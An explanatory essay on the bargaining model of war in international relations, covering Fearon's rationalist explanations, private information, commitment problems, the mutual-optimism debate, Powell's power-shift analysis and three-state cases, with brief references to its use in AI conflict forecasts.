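# Rationalist explanations of war: the bargaining model, its weaknesses, and what they mean for forecasts about AI

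## Why costly wars are a puzzle for rational states

The bargaining model of war, a theory in international relations, treats war as a failed negotiation. Suppose two states want the same province. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, and fighting kills people, costs money and often wrecks part of the prize. In the model, war happens when the two sides fail to reach or keep a deal that both would have preferred to fighting. Political scientists have built much of their work on war around the model since the 1990s. Some forecasts of war between states over artificial intelligence (AI), and of conflict between AI systems and people, now rely on it too, so it matters how well the model describes real wars.

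In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist Fearon gave the standard statement of the puzzle, which is that wars are costly but keep happening. One explanation is that leaders are irrational. Another is that the leaders who order a war enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens bear its costs. A third is that even rational leaders who consider the costs may end up fighting. Fearon addressed only the third kind, which he called rationalist explanations.

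Fearon thinks that war is puzzling even when leaders choose it as a costly but reasonable gamble. Historians often distinguish such wars from wars that nobody wanted, and the chosen wars can seem to need no further explanation because they looked worthwhile to the people who started them. But suppose a state loses a province after two years of fighting. Both sides would have done better if it had handed the province over at the start. Economists call an outcome inefficient when another available outcome would leave everyone better off, and war is inefficient in this sense whenever both sides lose something by fighting. Nobody knows at the start who will lose, but both sides know that fighting will have costs, and they can bargain over the likely result.

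### Dividing 100 dollars

Fearon illustrates the point with two people who have 100 dollars to divide. If they can agree on a split, they keep the money. Alternatively, each can pay 20 dollars to fight for an even chance of taking the whole 100.

Each person has an even chance of winning 100 dollars by fighting, which is worth 50 dollars on average. Fighting costs each of them 20 dollars, so its net value to each is 30 dollars. Someone who is indifferent to risk would therefore accept any split that gave them more than 30 dollars and reject any that gave them less. If both are indifferent to risk, they would both accept any split that gave each of them between 31 and 69 dollars.

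A deal can leave both sides better off than fighting only because fighting uses up resources. Two people with 100 dollars between them would have only 60 left after spending 40 on a fight. Settling saves that 40, and they can share it in many ways that leave both better off.

### The general form

The same reasoning works for any odds and any costs. The prize can be represented as a line from 0 to 1, where state A gets a share x and state B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both greater than zero.

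For A, fighting is worth p − c_A, so A prefers a deal whenever

x > p − c_A.

For B, fighting is worth 1 − p − c_B. A deal leaves B with 1 − x, so B prefers a deal whenever 1 − x > 1 − p − c_B, which rearranges to

x < p + c_B.

Both states therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This is the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, so it is never empty, because both costs are positive. In the 100-dollar example, p = 0.5 and each state's cost is 0.2, so the range is 0.3 to 0.7.

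If A is much stronger, with p = 0.8 and the same costs, the range runs from 0.6 to 1, which is as wide as before. B does badly in any of these deals, but B would also do badly in a war. So an unequal balance of power changes who gets what, but by itself it gives neither side a reason to fight rather than settle.

Fearon points out that the costs of war, c_A and c_B, are relative to the stakes. If two states have little to gain from beating each other, these costs are large even when the war would do little damage. By the same logic, they shrink when a state thinks its survival is at stake, which narrows the bargaining range. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, treats p either as A's chance of winning the whole prize or as the share of the prize that A would hold after a war. The two readings are equivalent for states that are indifferent to risk.

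Both states prefer any deal in the range to fighting, but A wants the top of the range and B wants the bottom. If A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and knows B's costs, A will ask for p + c_B (70 of the 100 dollars), which leaves B only just willing to accept. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare slides, bargains should therefore follow the distribution of power, without war. States sometimes fight anyway, so in those cases at least one of the model's assumptions must not hold.

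### What the result depends on

The argument depends mostly on p. Fearon assumes that there is one true probability that A would win, and that both states know this even when their estimates of it differ. Differing estimates can prevent a deal. If both people dividing the 100 dollars feel sure of winning, each values the fight at 80, and no split gives both of them 80. If each puts their own chance at 65 percent, each wants at least 45 dollars, so an even split still works. Above 70 percent each, no split works. In general, if A puts its own chance at p and B puts its own chance at r, the bargaining range disappears once p + r − 1 is greater than c_A + c_B.

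Two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of how a war would go, a principle that Fearon takes from the game theorist John Harsanyi. Conflicting estimates therefore don't fully explain war between rational states. If A and B disagree, each must know something that the other doesn't, and both could gain by pooling what they know. Military analysts may also study the same evidence and still disagree because war is complicated. Economists call this bounded rationality, meaning limits on how well people can reason, and the theory's strict definition of rationality excludes it.

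Fearon allows that bounded rationality, which his theory leaves out, may turn out to matter more than secret information in disagreements about power. He argues that if leaders reasoned as the theory requires, diplomatic records should show them concluding that an opponent who won't back down is probably stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, though leaders did often revise their views of an opponent's willingness to fight.

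The result also depends on states liking a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Dislike of risk makes deals easier. Suppose two people can fight over 100 dollars for free, with even odds of winning, and each values money by its square root. Fighting is then worth only as much to each as a certain 25 dollars, so both find any split from 25–75 to 75–25 at least as good as fighting. A leader who loves risk makes deals harder. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.

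The two sides must also be able to divide the prize. Imagine that the 100 dollars is a single note that nobody can change. Whoever goes without it would rather fight, since fighting is worth 30 and going without is worth nothing. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides list indivisible goods as a cause of war on a par with the others. Fearon accepts the logic but thinks few real disputes fit it. Most have many parts, and states can make up the difference with money or concessions on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Even an all-or-nothing prize can be assigned by lottery, which is apparently how some Mafia bosses shared out construction contracts. A coin toss for the note is worth 50 to each person, compared with 30 from fighting, provided the loser accepts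 the result. When states can't find such a compromise, Fearon suspects domestic politics is more to blame than the nature of the issue. Nationalism, for example, made it much harder for nineteenth- and twentieth-century leaders to trade territory than it had been for earlier princes.

Fearon lists those three assumptions explicitly and finds none of them particularly strong. Two others are easy to overlook because they are part of the set-up. There are only two parties, and each is a unitary actor, with one set of aims and full control of its own forces, so that "A prefers" has a definite meaning.

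### Why the older explanations fall short

Fearon used this range to re-examine several familiar explanations of war. For each one, he asked what stopped the two sides from settling.

The best-known explanation is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Man, the State, and War* (1959) that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it". Fearon accepts that anarchy matters, but argues that although it leaves states free to fight, it doesn't explain why they would do so when fighting harms them both. He makes a similar complaint about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbour less safe. Suppose a state arms and its frightened neighbour attacks. If the first state expected the attack, we still need to explain why it didn't settle instead. If it didn't, it miscalculated, and we need to explain why diplomacy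 failed to correct the mistake.

A deal can still be better for both sides when each expects to gain more from war than it would lose, so expected gains, another common explanation, are not enough to explain war. In the 100-dollar example, each person expects to win 50 from a fight that costs them 20, for a net gain of 30, but an even split would give each of them 50. Many scholars had assumed without much argument that rational states could reach a deadlock where no deal was better for both than war.

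An expected shift in power doesn't explain war by itself, though the intuition that it does is strong. A declining state that expects to be weaker in ten years may want to fight now. But the rising state wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak, and could offer concessions both now and later. War will also still be costly in ten years, so it isn't obvious why the declining state should expect to be attacked then. Fearon does eventually give both anarchy and shifting power a role in explaining war, but only by adding a commitment problem: the rising state can't bind itself to keep its promises once it is strong.

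This argument shows only that the older explanations are logically incomplete. Anarchy and shifting power may still have mattered a great deal in actual wars.

### Where the idea came from

Parts of Fearon's argument had appeared in earlier work, and he didn't claim to have invented them. In the 1820s the Prussian officer Clausewitz wrote in *On War* that the value of the political object determines how much a state will sacrifice for it, and that peace follows once the sacrifice exceeds that value. If both sides had equally strong motives for peace, they would "meet in the centre of their political difference", and where forces are very unequal the weaker side may give way after merely comparing strength. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) called most conflicts "essentially bargaining situations", since the adversaries nearly always share an interest in avoiding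 mutual damage. He compared war to a strike, where the most successful strike may be one that never takes place. Waltz supplied the emphasis on anarchy, and the historian Geoffrey Blainey supplied the emphasis on relative strength in *The Causes of War* (1973), where he called war "a dispute about measurements". But Blainey attributed much of the mismeasurement to national moods that had no basis in fact, and Fearon remarks that this hardly sounds like a rationalist explanation. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter 2004) reviews later work that treats the start, conduct and end of a war as a single bargaining process.

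### Three criticisms and the assumptions they attack

Schelling warned that a theory built on rational behaviour might prove either a good approximation of reality or a caricature. Three criticisms bear on which of these the bargaining model is.

One objection is that states are organisations, not single minds, so they may not behave as unitary actors. Fearon anticipated this. He wrote in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate, if cumbersome, label for his subject, and that he was setting aside leaders who profit from war while the population pays, though he believed such cases were very important in practice. If one side of the 100-dollar dispute has a ruler who collects the winnings and pays none of the costs, the fight is worth 50 to that ruler, and the range of possible deals shrinks from 30–70 to 50–70. If the war also brings the ruler a private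 benefit worth 30 dollars, perhaps a longer stay in office, the fight is worth 80. The other side will concede at most 70, so no deal is possible.

A different criticism is that the outcome of fighting is hard to know. It challenges the assumption that there is one true probability of victory, or at least that two competent governments with the same evidence would agree on it. Accident and confusion in combat, which Clausewitz called friction, could leave two honest general staffs with quite different estimates even if neither kept secrets from the other. How much this matters depends on the costs of war. If war costs each side 20 dollars, both sides have to put their own chances of winning above 70 percent before the bargaining range closes. If it costs each side 5 dollars, estimates above 55 percent are enough.

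The remaining criticism is that politics usually has more than two sides. This challenges the model's two-party set-up and the proof that a range exists, which compares one deal with one war between A and B. With a third state, p depends on which side that state joins. A or B may also abandon a split that satisfies both if the third state offers it something better.

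## How two rational states can still end up at war

Even if all of the model's assumptions hold, a bargaining range only means that acceptable deals exist. The two states still have to find one and keep it. Fearon describes two main ways rational states could fail. One state may know something about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other doesn't, and have a reason to mislead the other about it (private information). Or both states may prefer a deal to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it (a commitment problem).

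### The risk-return trade-off

If A knows B's cost of war, it can demand the most that B will accept, and there is no war. Suppose instead that A knows only that B's cost is between 0 and 0.4 of the prize, with every value equally likely, while B knows its exact cost. Both sides agree that A has an even chance of winning, so p = 0.5, and A knows that war would cost it 0.1 of the prize. A makes a single demand, x, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

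B gets 1 − x by accepting and 0.5 − c_B by fighting, so it fights whenever its cost is below x − 0.5. A demand of 0.5 is safe, because B would accept it even if war cost B nothing. For demands between 0.5 and 0.9, the risk of war is (x − 0.5)/0.4. A gets x if B accepts and 0.4 if B fights, because A has an even chance of winning the whole prize and war costs it 0.1.

| A's demand | Risk of war | What A can expect on average |
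|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A does best by demanding 0.65. Asking for 0.5 would guarantee peace, but A accepts a 37.5 percent risk of war in return for a better deal if B gives in. Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off. If B's cost turns out to be 0.1, any split giving A between 0.4 and 0.6 would have been better for both sides than war, but they fight because A demanded 0.65.

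If B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum C, A's best demand is p + (C − c_A)/2, and the risk of war is (C − c_A)/2C. The balance of power, p, affects how much A asks for but not how likely war is, as long as A's best demand is less than the whole prize. A's own costs do affect the risk. If war would cost A 0.4 instead of 0.1, A would make the safe demand. Fearon proves more generally that, for a broad range of beliefs about B's costs, A will run some risk of war if its own costs are low enough. A and B can fight even though they agree completely about their relative strength, so Blainey was wrong to think that states must disagree about it to go to war.

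A's demand is final, which may seem unrealistic. If B accepts 0.65, A learns that war would cost B at least 0.15, and A might then demand more. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) studies a version where A can withdraw its offer after B accepts it, and finds that A wouldn't want to. In the example, A's best demand after an acceptance is still 0.65. Any B that would refuse 0.65 would also refuse a higher demand, so A had already taken those refusals into account. The paper also lets A keep bargaining after a refusal. This changes the bargaining, because A can weaken B's position by delaying, but the effect fades as the two states become more patient.

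### Cheap talk and costly signals

B could try to avoid a war by telling A how much fighting would cost it. If war would cost B only 0.05, B will fight rather than accept a demand of 0.65, and A would do better to know this in advance. But if A reduced its demand whenever B claimed a low cost, B would make the same claim even if its cost were 0.4, because it would still want a smaller demand. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from the claim.

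Economists call statements like this cheap talk, because the speaker loses nothing by making them. Fearon proved that cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the overall risk of war in this model. His proof covers only cases where A doesn't choose randomly between demands. He suspected the result held more widely but couldn't prove it.

States sometimes want to hide their strength rather than exaggerate it. A government with a good plan of attack can't reveal the plan to prove that it would win, because the other side would prepare for it. Fearon thinks Japan was in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. He adds that nobody had yet worked out the theory of hiding military strength in as much detail as the theory of bluffing about resolve.

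To be convincing, B has to send a costly signal, which means doing something it wouldn't do if it were bluffing. Fearon lists five common kinds: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops in another country, and making public commitments that would hurt leaders politically at home if they backed down. He points out that the last kind doesn't fit a model that treats states as unitary actors, because it assumes leaders answer to an audience.

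Actions that risk war are often good signals of a state's willingness to fight, because a more willing state has less to fear from them. Suppose that mobilising troops creates a one-in-ten chance of war but, if war is avoided, gets a state 2 dollars more in a settlement. A state that would be 5 dollars worse off in a war than in a settlement has an expected loss of 50 cents from the risk, so it mobilises. A state that would be 40 dollars worse off has an expected loss of 4 dollars, so it does not. The rival can then tell the two apart, but only because the first state accepted a real chance of war.

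States can also fight to send a signal. Fearon suggests that a state might fight a war it would rather avoid so that other states don't think it gives in easily. A rising state might also fight to prove that it is stronger than others think.

### Can mutual optimism cause war?

Blainey argued that wars happen because each side is too confident of winning. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and they disagree about whether it can cause a war between fully rational states.

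Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argue that mutual optimism can't lead two rational states to war, and illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They then decide, at the same time, whether to bet that their own number is higher. If both agree to bet, the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and each pays a small fee. Otherwise, nothing happens.

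If Alice rolls a 4, betting looks worthwhile, because a 4 beats three of Bob's possible rolls and loses to only two. But Bob can reason the same way, so he will bet only if he has at least a 4. Against those rolls, the best Alice can do with a 4 is tie, so she should bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out and do the same, so betting with a 5 is also a bad idea. That leaves only 6s, and two players with 6s would tie and lose the fee, so neither of them ever bets.

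Suppose two governments each have a secret report on the quality of their own troops. If one is willing to fight, the other should infer that its rival's report was good and become less confident. Fey and Ramsay prove that war can't happen in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone, if four conditions hold: the two sides start with the same beliefs before they see their secret information, they interpret that information rationally, both know when a war is about to happen, and war requires the consent of both. They also show that the result still holds under some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as ignoring bad news.

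The controversial condition is that both sides must consent to war. In these models, either state can get a negotiated settlement by asking for one, even if its opponent would rather fight. Fey and Ramsay wanted to study mutual optimism by itself, so they needed a setting where war couldn't happen without it. They don't claim that all crises are like this.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that this condition, not anything about optimism, prevents war. They prefer the standard model, where one state makes an offer and the other can attack. Suppose the disputed good is worth 1 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The state that wants concessions is either strong, with a 60 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 percent chance. Its opponent can offer 0.5, which either type would accept, or 0.3, which only the weak type would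 accept. The lower offer is better for the opponent if it thinks the state is probably weak. War therefore happens in this model if and only if both sides are optimistic, the opponent because it thinks the state is probably weak and the state because it is in fact strong.

Fey and Ramsay had already criticised models like this one for not allowing another offer after a refusal. By then, the state that made the low offer knows that it faces a strong opponent and would prefer to offer 0.5. If the two governments had a hotline, they would settle. Slantchev and Tarar answer that a refusal doesn't always remove optimism. With three types of opponent instead of two, a state may still think after a refusal that it is probably not facing the strongest. The same is true in the earlier example with a range of costs. If B unexpectedly got one more offer after refusing A's demand for 0.65, A would know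 that war would cost B less than 0.15. A's best final demand would be 0.525, which still carries a one-in-six risk of war.

They also built a model with a permanent hotline. A state that is happy with the status quo can always respond to a refusal by continuing to negotiate, and its opponent can't attack while it does. War never happens, but the unhappy state never gets any concessions, even though it would do better by fighting. Slantchev and Tarar consider this result absurd.

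Fey and Ramsay responded in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011) that when either side can start a war, mutual optimism is not always necessary or sufficient for one. The close match between war and optimism in Slantchev and Tarar's simplest model does depend on a narrow setting where only one side has private information.

Both pairs accept that private information can matter in explaining war, so much of the dispute is about what counts as mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar's assumption is more realistic, since a government that wants to fight doesn't usually need its enemy's consent. In the dice game, Alice doesn't bet because she treats Bob's willingness to bet as evidence about his roll. Fearon looked in diplomatic records for this kind of reasoning about an opponent's strength and couldn't find it. If leaders don't reason this way, overconfidence on both sides could cause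 wars that a theory of fully rational states would rule out.

### Two complaints about private information

Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), agrees that private information helps explain many wars but objects to relying on it alone, partly because it explains long wars poorly. If states fight because they are unsure of each other's strength or resolve, they should learn from the fighting. Powell cites Fearon's later finding that the two sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and resolve after a few years, yet many such wars continue.

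Powell's other complaint is that these models can't explain why a state would become more willing to fight as it learns more about its enemy. In the standard model, a state that knows exactly what its opponent would settle for would always rather concede that much than fight. The opponent will settle for what it expects to get from a war, so the state that makes the concession keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting.

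On this account, Britain went to war in 1939 because it didn't know what Hitler wanted and offered him too little. Powell thinks this is a bizarre reading of the history. Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain that he wanted a free hand in the east, which it wouldn't give him. Powell acknowledges that his reading involves a judgement about what would have happened if both sides had known everything. Hitler might not have provoked a crisis over Poland in 1939 if he had been sure that Britain would fight. But Britain was plainly standing firm when he attacked it in 1940, so it is hard to blame that attack on doubts about British resolve.

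To explain such cases, Powell studies models where both sides know everything relevant and still fight because of a commitment problem.

### The advantage of striking first

Fearon introduces commitment problems with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have an open gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to do so. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because they can punish cheating later, but a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

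States face the same problem if attacking first improves their chances enough. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and p_s its chance if B attacks first. A will keep to a deal only if its share is worth more than attacking:

x > p_f − c_A.

B will keep to it only if 1 − x > 1 − p_s − c_B, which means

x < p_s + c_B.

No value of x can satisfy both if p_f − c_A is greater than p_s + c_B. Rearranging gives the condition under which no deal can hold:

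p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B.

Suppose two states can divide 100 dollars or fight for all of it at a cost of 20 each. If whoever attacks first has a 60 percent chance of winning, attacking first is worth 40 dollars on average, and any split that gives both sides more than 40 will hold. If the first attacker has a 75 percent chance, attacking first is worth 55, and no split can give both sides that much. Both would still do better with an even split than with a war in which they attack at the same moment, since that war is worth only 30 to each. Powell warns that Fearon is easy to misunderstand on this point. Even when the first-strike advantage is very large, there are always deals that both sides prefer to war, but neither side can trust the other to keep them.

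Fearon also distinguishes this kind of advantage from two others that people confuse with it. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of workable deals narrows, but there is no commitment problem. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war becomes riskier for everyone, and states that care mainly about survival may become more willing to settle.

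He doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a preemptive war by itself. European leaders in 1914 apparently believed strongly in this advantage, but their countries had been at peace with the same weapons before the crisis. He thinks it more often makes other problems worse. When few deals can hold, a small misjudgement or a few costly signals may rule them all out.

### Rising and declining powers

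A preventive war is one that a declining state starts to avoid the worse terms it expects later. To model this, Fearon has two states divide a prize in every period. A, the rising state, makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war gets the whole prize in every period from then on. Each side values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, so if δ = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents now. A's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 in every later period.

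It is easiest to start with the second period. If B fights then, it can expect (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − c_B, where dividing by 1 − δ adds up the value of all the periods to come. A will leave B just willing to accept, so it demands

x2 = p2 + c_B(1 − δ)

in every period from the second onwards. B can foresee this in the first period. The most generous thing A can do is to let B have the whole prize for that one period, so the most that B can get by staying at peace is

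1 + δ(1 − x2)/(1 − δ).

If B fights in the first period, while it is still relatively strong, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − c_B.

B fights when this is greater than the best that peace can offer. Substituting for x2 and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives

δp2 − p1 > c_B(1 − δ)².

With δ = 0.9, p1 = 0.3 and c_B = 1, owning the whole prize forever is worth 10, and war would cost B a tenth of that. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.01. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.33, so B attacks. Fighting now is worth 6 to B, while peace is worth at most 2.8 because A will take 80 percent of the prize in every later period. If A's chance rises only to 0.34, the left-hand side is 0.006 and B stays at peace, which can be worth up to 6.04.

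B does better by fighting once p2 is above about 0.344. Raising B's cost of war, c_B, to 5, half the value of the prize, would raise that threshold only to about 0.389. A higher cost makes B less willing to fight now, but it also lets A demand more later, which makes peace worse for B.

In the first example, B attacks even though both states could do better without a war. If war would also cost A 1, both would rather have a permanent split that gives A between 20 and 40 percent than fight now. A would promise to keep to such a split, but once it is stronger it can get 80 percent, and nobody can force it to keep its promise.

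In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whereas in the usual account of preventive war it fears that its rival will attack later. Neither state needs to be greedy or mistaken about the other's motives, and they agree about how power will shift. B also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself to fight in the second period rather than accept worse terms, A couldn't exploit its new strength, and B wouldn't need to attack now.

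The rising state may be able to avoid war by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon suggests this is how compensation worked in older European diplomacy, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. He thinks the fear of decline, like first strikes, probably leads to war mostly in combination with other causes, by making a state more willing to take risks in a crisis.

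### Concessions that shift power

Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of military strength. If B gives up a mountain pass, A may be better able to invade and can then demand more. Both states might prefer that A get the pass without a war, as long as A demanded nothing further. If A can't commit to that, B may prefer to fight over the pass. Fearon thinks this may help explain why Finland refused Stalin's demand for some small islands in 1939.

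Appeasement fails under stricter conditions than this seems to imply. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it already holds. If each small piece of land changes the odds only slightly, the states never fight. A takes a little more each time, always leaving B just willing to accept the loss rather than go to war.

War becomes possible if gaining a small piece of land would cause a sudden jump in a state's chance of winning. How large the jump must be depends on which state makes the offers. When the state that wants more land makes them, Powell shows that patient states may fight over a jump of any size. When the state under pressure makes them, it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war, so it is willing to give up more. War then requires a jump of more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that war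 would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points, and few rivers or ridges change the chance of winning by that much.

### Indivisible prizes

Fearon's third possible explanation of war is that the states can't divide what they are fighting over, as can seem to be the case with a mountain pass. He doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility isn't a separate explanation for war. Suppose two states want a prize worth 1 that only one of them can have. A war gives it to A with probability p and to B with probability 1 − p, and destroys a fraction d of its value. A lottery with the same odds would give each side the same chance of winning without the destruction. A can expect p from the lottery and only p(1 − d) from the war, and B also does better with the lottery. So there is always an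 agreement that both prefer to fighting, even if the prize is indivisible.

Whoever loses a coin toss for the 100-dollar note would still rather fight than go without, and will fight unless something forces them to accept the result. Powell compares this with arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of going to court only if the loser can't sue anyway. On this view, indivisibility is another commitment problem, which reduces the number of rationalist explanations of war from three to two.

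Other scholars had begun to give indivisibility a larger role. Hassner argued that people often see sacred places as impossible to divide, and Goddard argued that the claims states make while bargaining can make territory indivisible. Powell allows that states may bargain harder over such things, but argues that they would still need a reason to prefer a costly way of deciding who gets them.

### Large, rapid shifts in power

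Powell tries to show that one mechanism lies behind preventive wars, first strikes and concessions that shift power, which would make "commitment problem" more than a label for unrelated failures to keep a deal. In each case, a temporarily strong state can use force to secure a certain share of the prize. Its rival would have to offer at least that much to keep the peace, but the rival will soon be stronger and can't promise to keep providing it.

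Let V be the value of the whole prize over time. Let M_A and M_B be what each state could secure by fighting, and suppose A is about to become stronger. The most that A can offer B now is the whole of the current period's prize, plus whatever is left in the future after A takes what it will then be able to secure. If B can get more than that by fighting, no promise that A could be expected to keep will stop it. The condition is

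δM_A(next period) − M_A(now) > V − [M_A(now) + M_B(now)].

The left-hand side is how much A's power grows, and the right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting. War follows if the shift in power is larger than the savings.

The speed of a change in power matters as well as its size. In the preventive-war example, V is 10 and each side has a war cost of 1. A could secure 2 by fighting now and B could secure 6, so peace saves 2. If A's chance of winning jumps to 0.7, A can secure 6 next period. The shift is 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4, which is more than 2, so war follows. If the same rise happened in four equal steps, the shift in any one period would be at most 0.7, which is too small to meet the condition for war.

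Powell's condition is harder to meet than Fearon's. With these numbers, it guarantees war only if A's chance of winning rises above about 0.54, while in Fearon's model 0.344 is enough. The thresholds differ because Powell's condition assumes only that A will insist on what it could get by fighting. In Fearon's model A makes every demand, so it will also take everything the two states save by not fighting, and can promise B even less. If A's chance rises to a level between the two thresholds, whether the states fight depends on who has the bargaining power.

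Powell applies the same idea to first strikes. A state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to attack first, which shifts power towards the rival, whereas in the mountain pass example the concession causes the shift. Forecasts of war over AI also use this logic, with AI causing the sudden change in power.

The mechanism can also work inside a state, if we drop the assumption that states are unitary actors. Powell considers a government that is more likely to stay in power if it wins a war than if it settles. Suppose the government has a 70 percent chance of winning and war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The other state would then concede at most 0.73 of the prize. Suppose also that whoever governs keeps 90 percent of what the state gets, and that the government has a 50 percent chance of surviving a settlement but a 90 percent chance of surviving a victory. The best possible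 settlement is worth about 0.37 to the government, while fighting is worth about 0.52. The opposition would gain by letting the government keep a larger share of a settlement, but it can't commit to doing so once it takes power. Two unitary states facing the same odds and destruction would have settled.

Powell ends with a commitment problem that can arise without any shift in power. Most bargaining models count the cost of war but not the cost of being armed well enough to prevent one. If two patient states have to spend 15 percent of their joint resources on defence forever, and a war would destroy only 10 percent, at least one of them will prefer to fight, because winning would let it stop paying for deterrence. Powell quotes a letter President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the United States was considering how to deter a Soviet Union that would soon have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower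 worried that paying for deterrence indefinitely would drive the country either to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

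## What changes when there are more than two states

In the two-state model, there is always a deal both sides prefer to war, even if they fail to reach or keep it. With three states, there may be no division of the prize that stops everyone from attacking, even if all three know each other's strength and could enforce any agreement they signed.

### Three equal states and one prize

Suppose three equally strong states share 100 dollars. Any two of them are sure to defeat the third if they attack it together, and each attacker pays 5 dollars. An equal split gives each state about 33 dollars. If A and B attack C and split everything equally, each ends up with 45 dollars after costs.

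Other splits have the same problem. If A and B attack C, they gain C's share and pay 10 dollars between them, so the attack is worthwhile whenever C has more than 10 dollars. The same is true of attacks on A or B. A split is therefore safe only if nobody has more than 10 dollars, which is impossible when the total is more than 30.

More generally, let the prize be worth 1 and let each attacker pay c. A and B can get 1 − 2c between them by attacking C, so a division deters them only if

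x_A + x_B ≥ 1 − 2c.

The other two pairs have matching conditions. Adding all three counts each state's share twice, and the shares sum to 1, so

2 ≥ 3 − 6c,

which means that c must be at least one sixth. If c is lower, no division deters every pair. If war cost each attacker 20 dollars, as in the original two-person example, an equal split of the 100 dollars would hold. At 5 dollars, no split does.

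Jackson and Morelli (2009) use a similar example in *The Reasons for Wars* to argue that bargaining among several states is one of the reasons rational states fight. Game theorists say that such a game has an empty core, meaning that for every possible division, some group could do better by rejecting it.

War is still wasteful with three states, and for any particular war there is a split that all three would prefer. If A and B are about to attack C and expect 45 dollars each, a split of 46, 46 and 8 is better for everyone. But under that split A and C get only 54 dollars between them, and they could get 90 by attacking B. A deal among three states has to be better than three different wars, rather than the single war that two states could fight.

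The example doesn't prove that anyone will fight. C could offer A 60 dollars to change sides, B could make a better offer, and so on without end. Whether this leads to war depends on details the example leaves out, such as who can make offers and whether an attack can begin before the next offer arrives.

### Can the attackers trust each other?

A and B also have to divide what they take from C. Once C is gone, B may be left alone with a stronger A that wants everything. This is the commitment problem again, now within the alliance, and it can protect C by making B reluctant to join an attack.

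The economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied this problem in small ruling groups, such as military juntas. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) summarises their argument and builds on it. Suppose three members of a junta hold 30, 33 and 37 percent of the power, and the larger side always wins a fight. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker member therefore refuses to take part, and all three stay in power.

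In Polborn and Polborn's model, the weaker side sometimes wins. A side with strength a beats a side with strength d with probability a^α/(a^α + d^α), so a higher α makes strength more decisive. If α = 2, the members with 30 and 33 percent together have a 74 percent chance of removing the strongest. They then fight each other, and the weaker one has a 45 percent chance of winning. Its overall chance of ending up with everything is 34 percent, which is better than the 30 percent share it gets in peace, so it joins the alliance even though it expects to fight its ally later. If α = 10, its overall chance is only 28 percent and it refuses.

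But refusing may not keep the peace, because with α still at 10, the middle member can attack the strongest on its own. If the weakest stays out, it has to fight whoever wins, and its chance of being the final survivor is about 15 percent. Joining the attack raises that chance to 28 percent, so the middle member can count on the weakest's help, which gives the middle member a 72 percent chance of taking everything.

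Conflict is more likely in this model than between most states, because fighting destroys nothing and nobody can pay an attacker to stop. If war between A and B were destructive, they would have a bargaining range for dividing C's territory. They would still need to trust each other to keep the bargain, so the three-state example is most convincing when the attackers would be evenly matched after their victory.

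### When states disagree about a policy

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) shows that adding a third state to a pair (a dyad) can make war unavoidable, even without any alliance to divide the spoils. In Gallop's model, three states disagree about a policy, represented as a point on a line. Each state has a favourite point and is worse off the further the policy is from it. Someone proposes a policy, choosing one that will keep the peace if any can. Each state then accepts it or attacks one of the others, and if only two are fighting, the third can join. The winner sets the policy. Nobody has private information, and any agreement is enforceable.

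In one of Gallop's examples, state 1 wants the policy to be 0, state 2 wants 0.1 and state 3 wants 1. State 2 is three times as strong as each of the others but would find war very costly. State 1 will attack if the policy is above 0.36, and state 3 will attack if it is below 0.4. No policy satisfies both of them, so there is a war.

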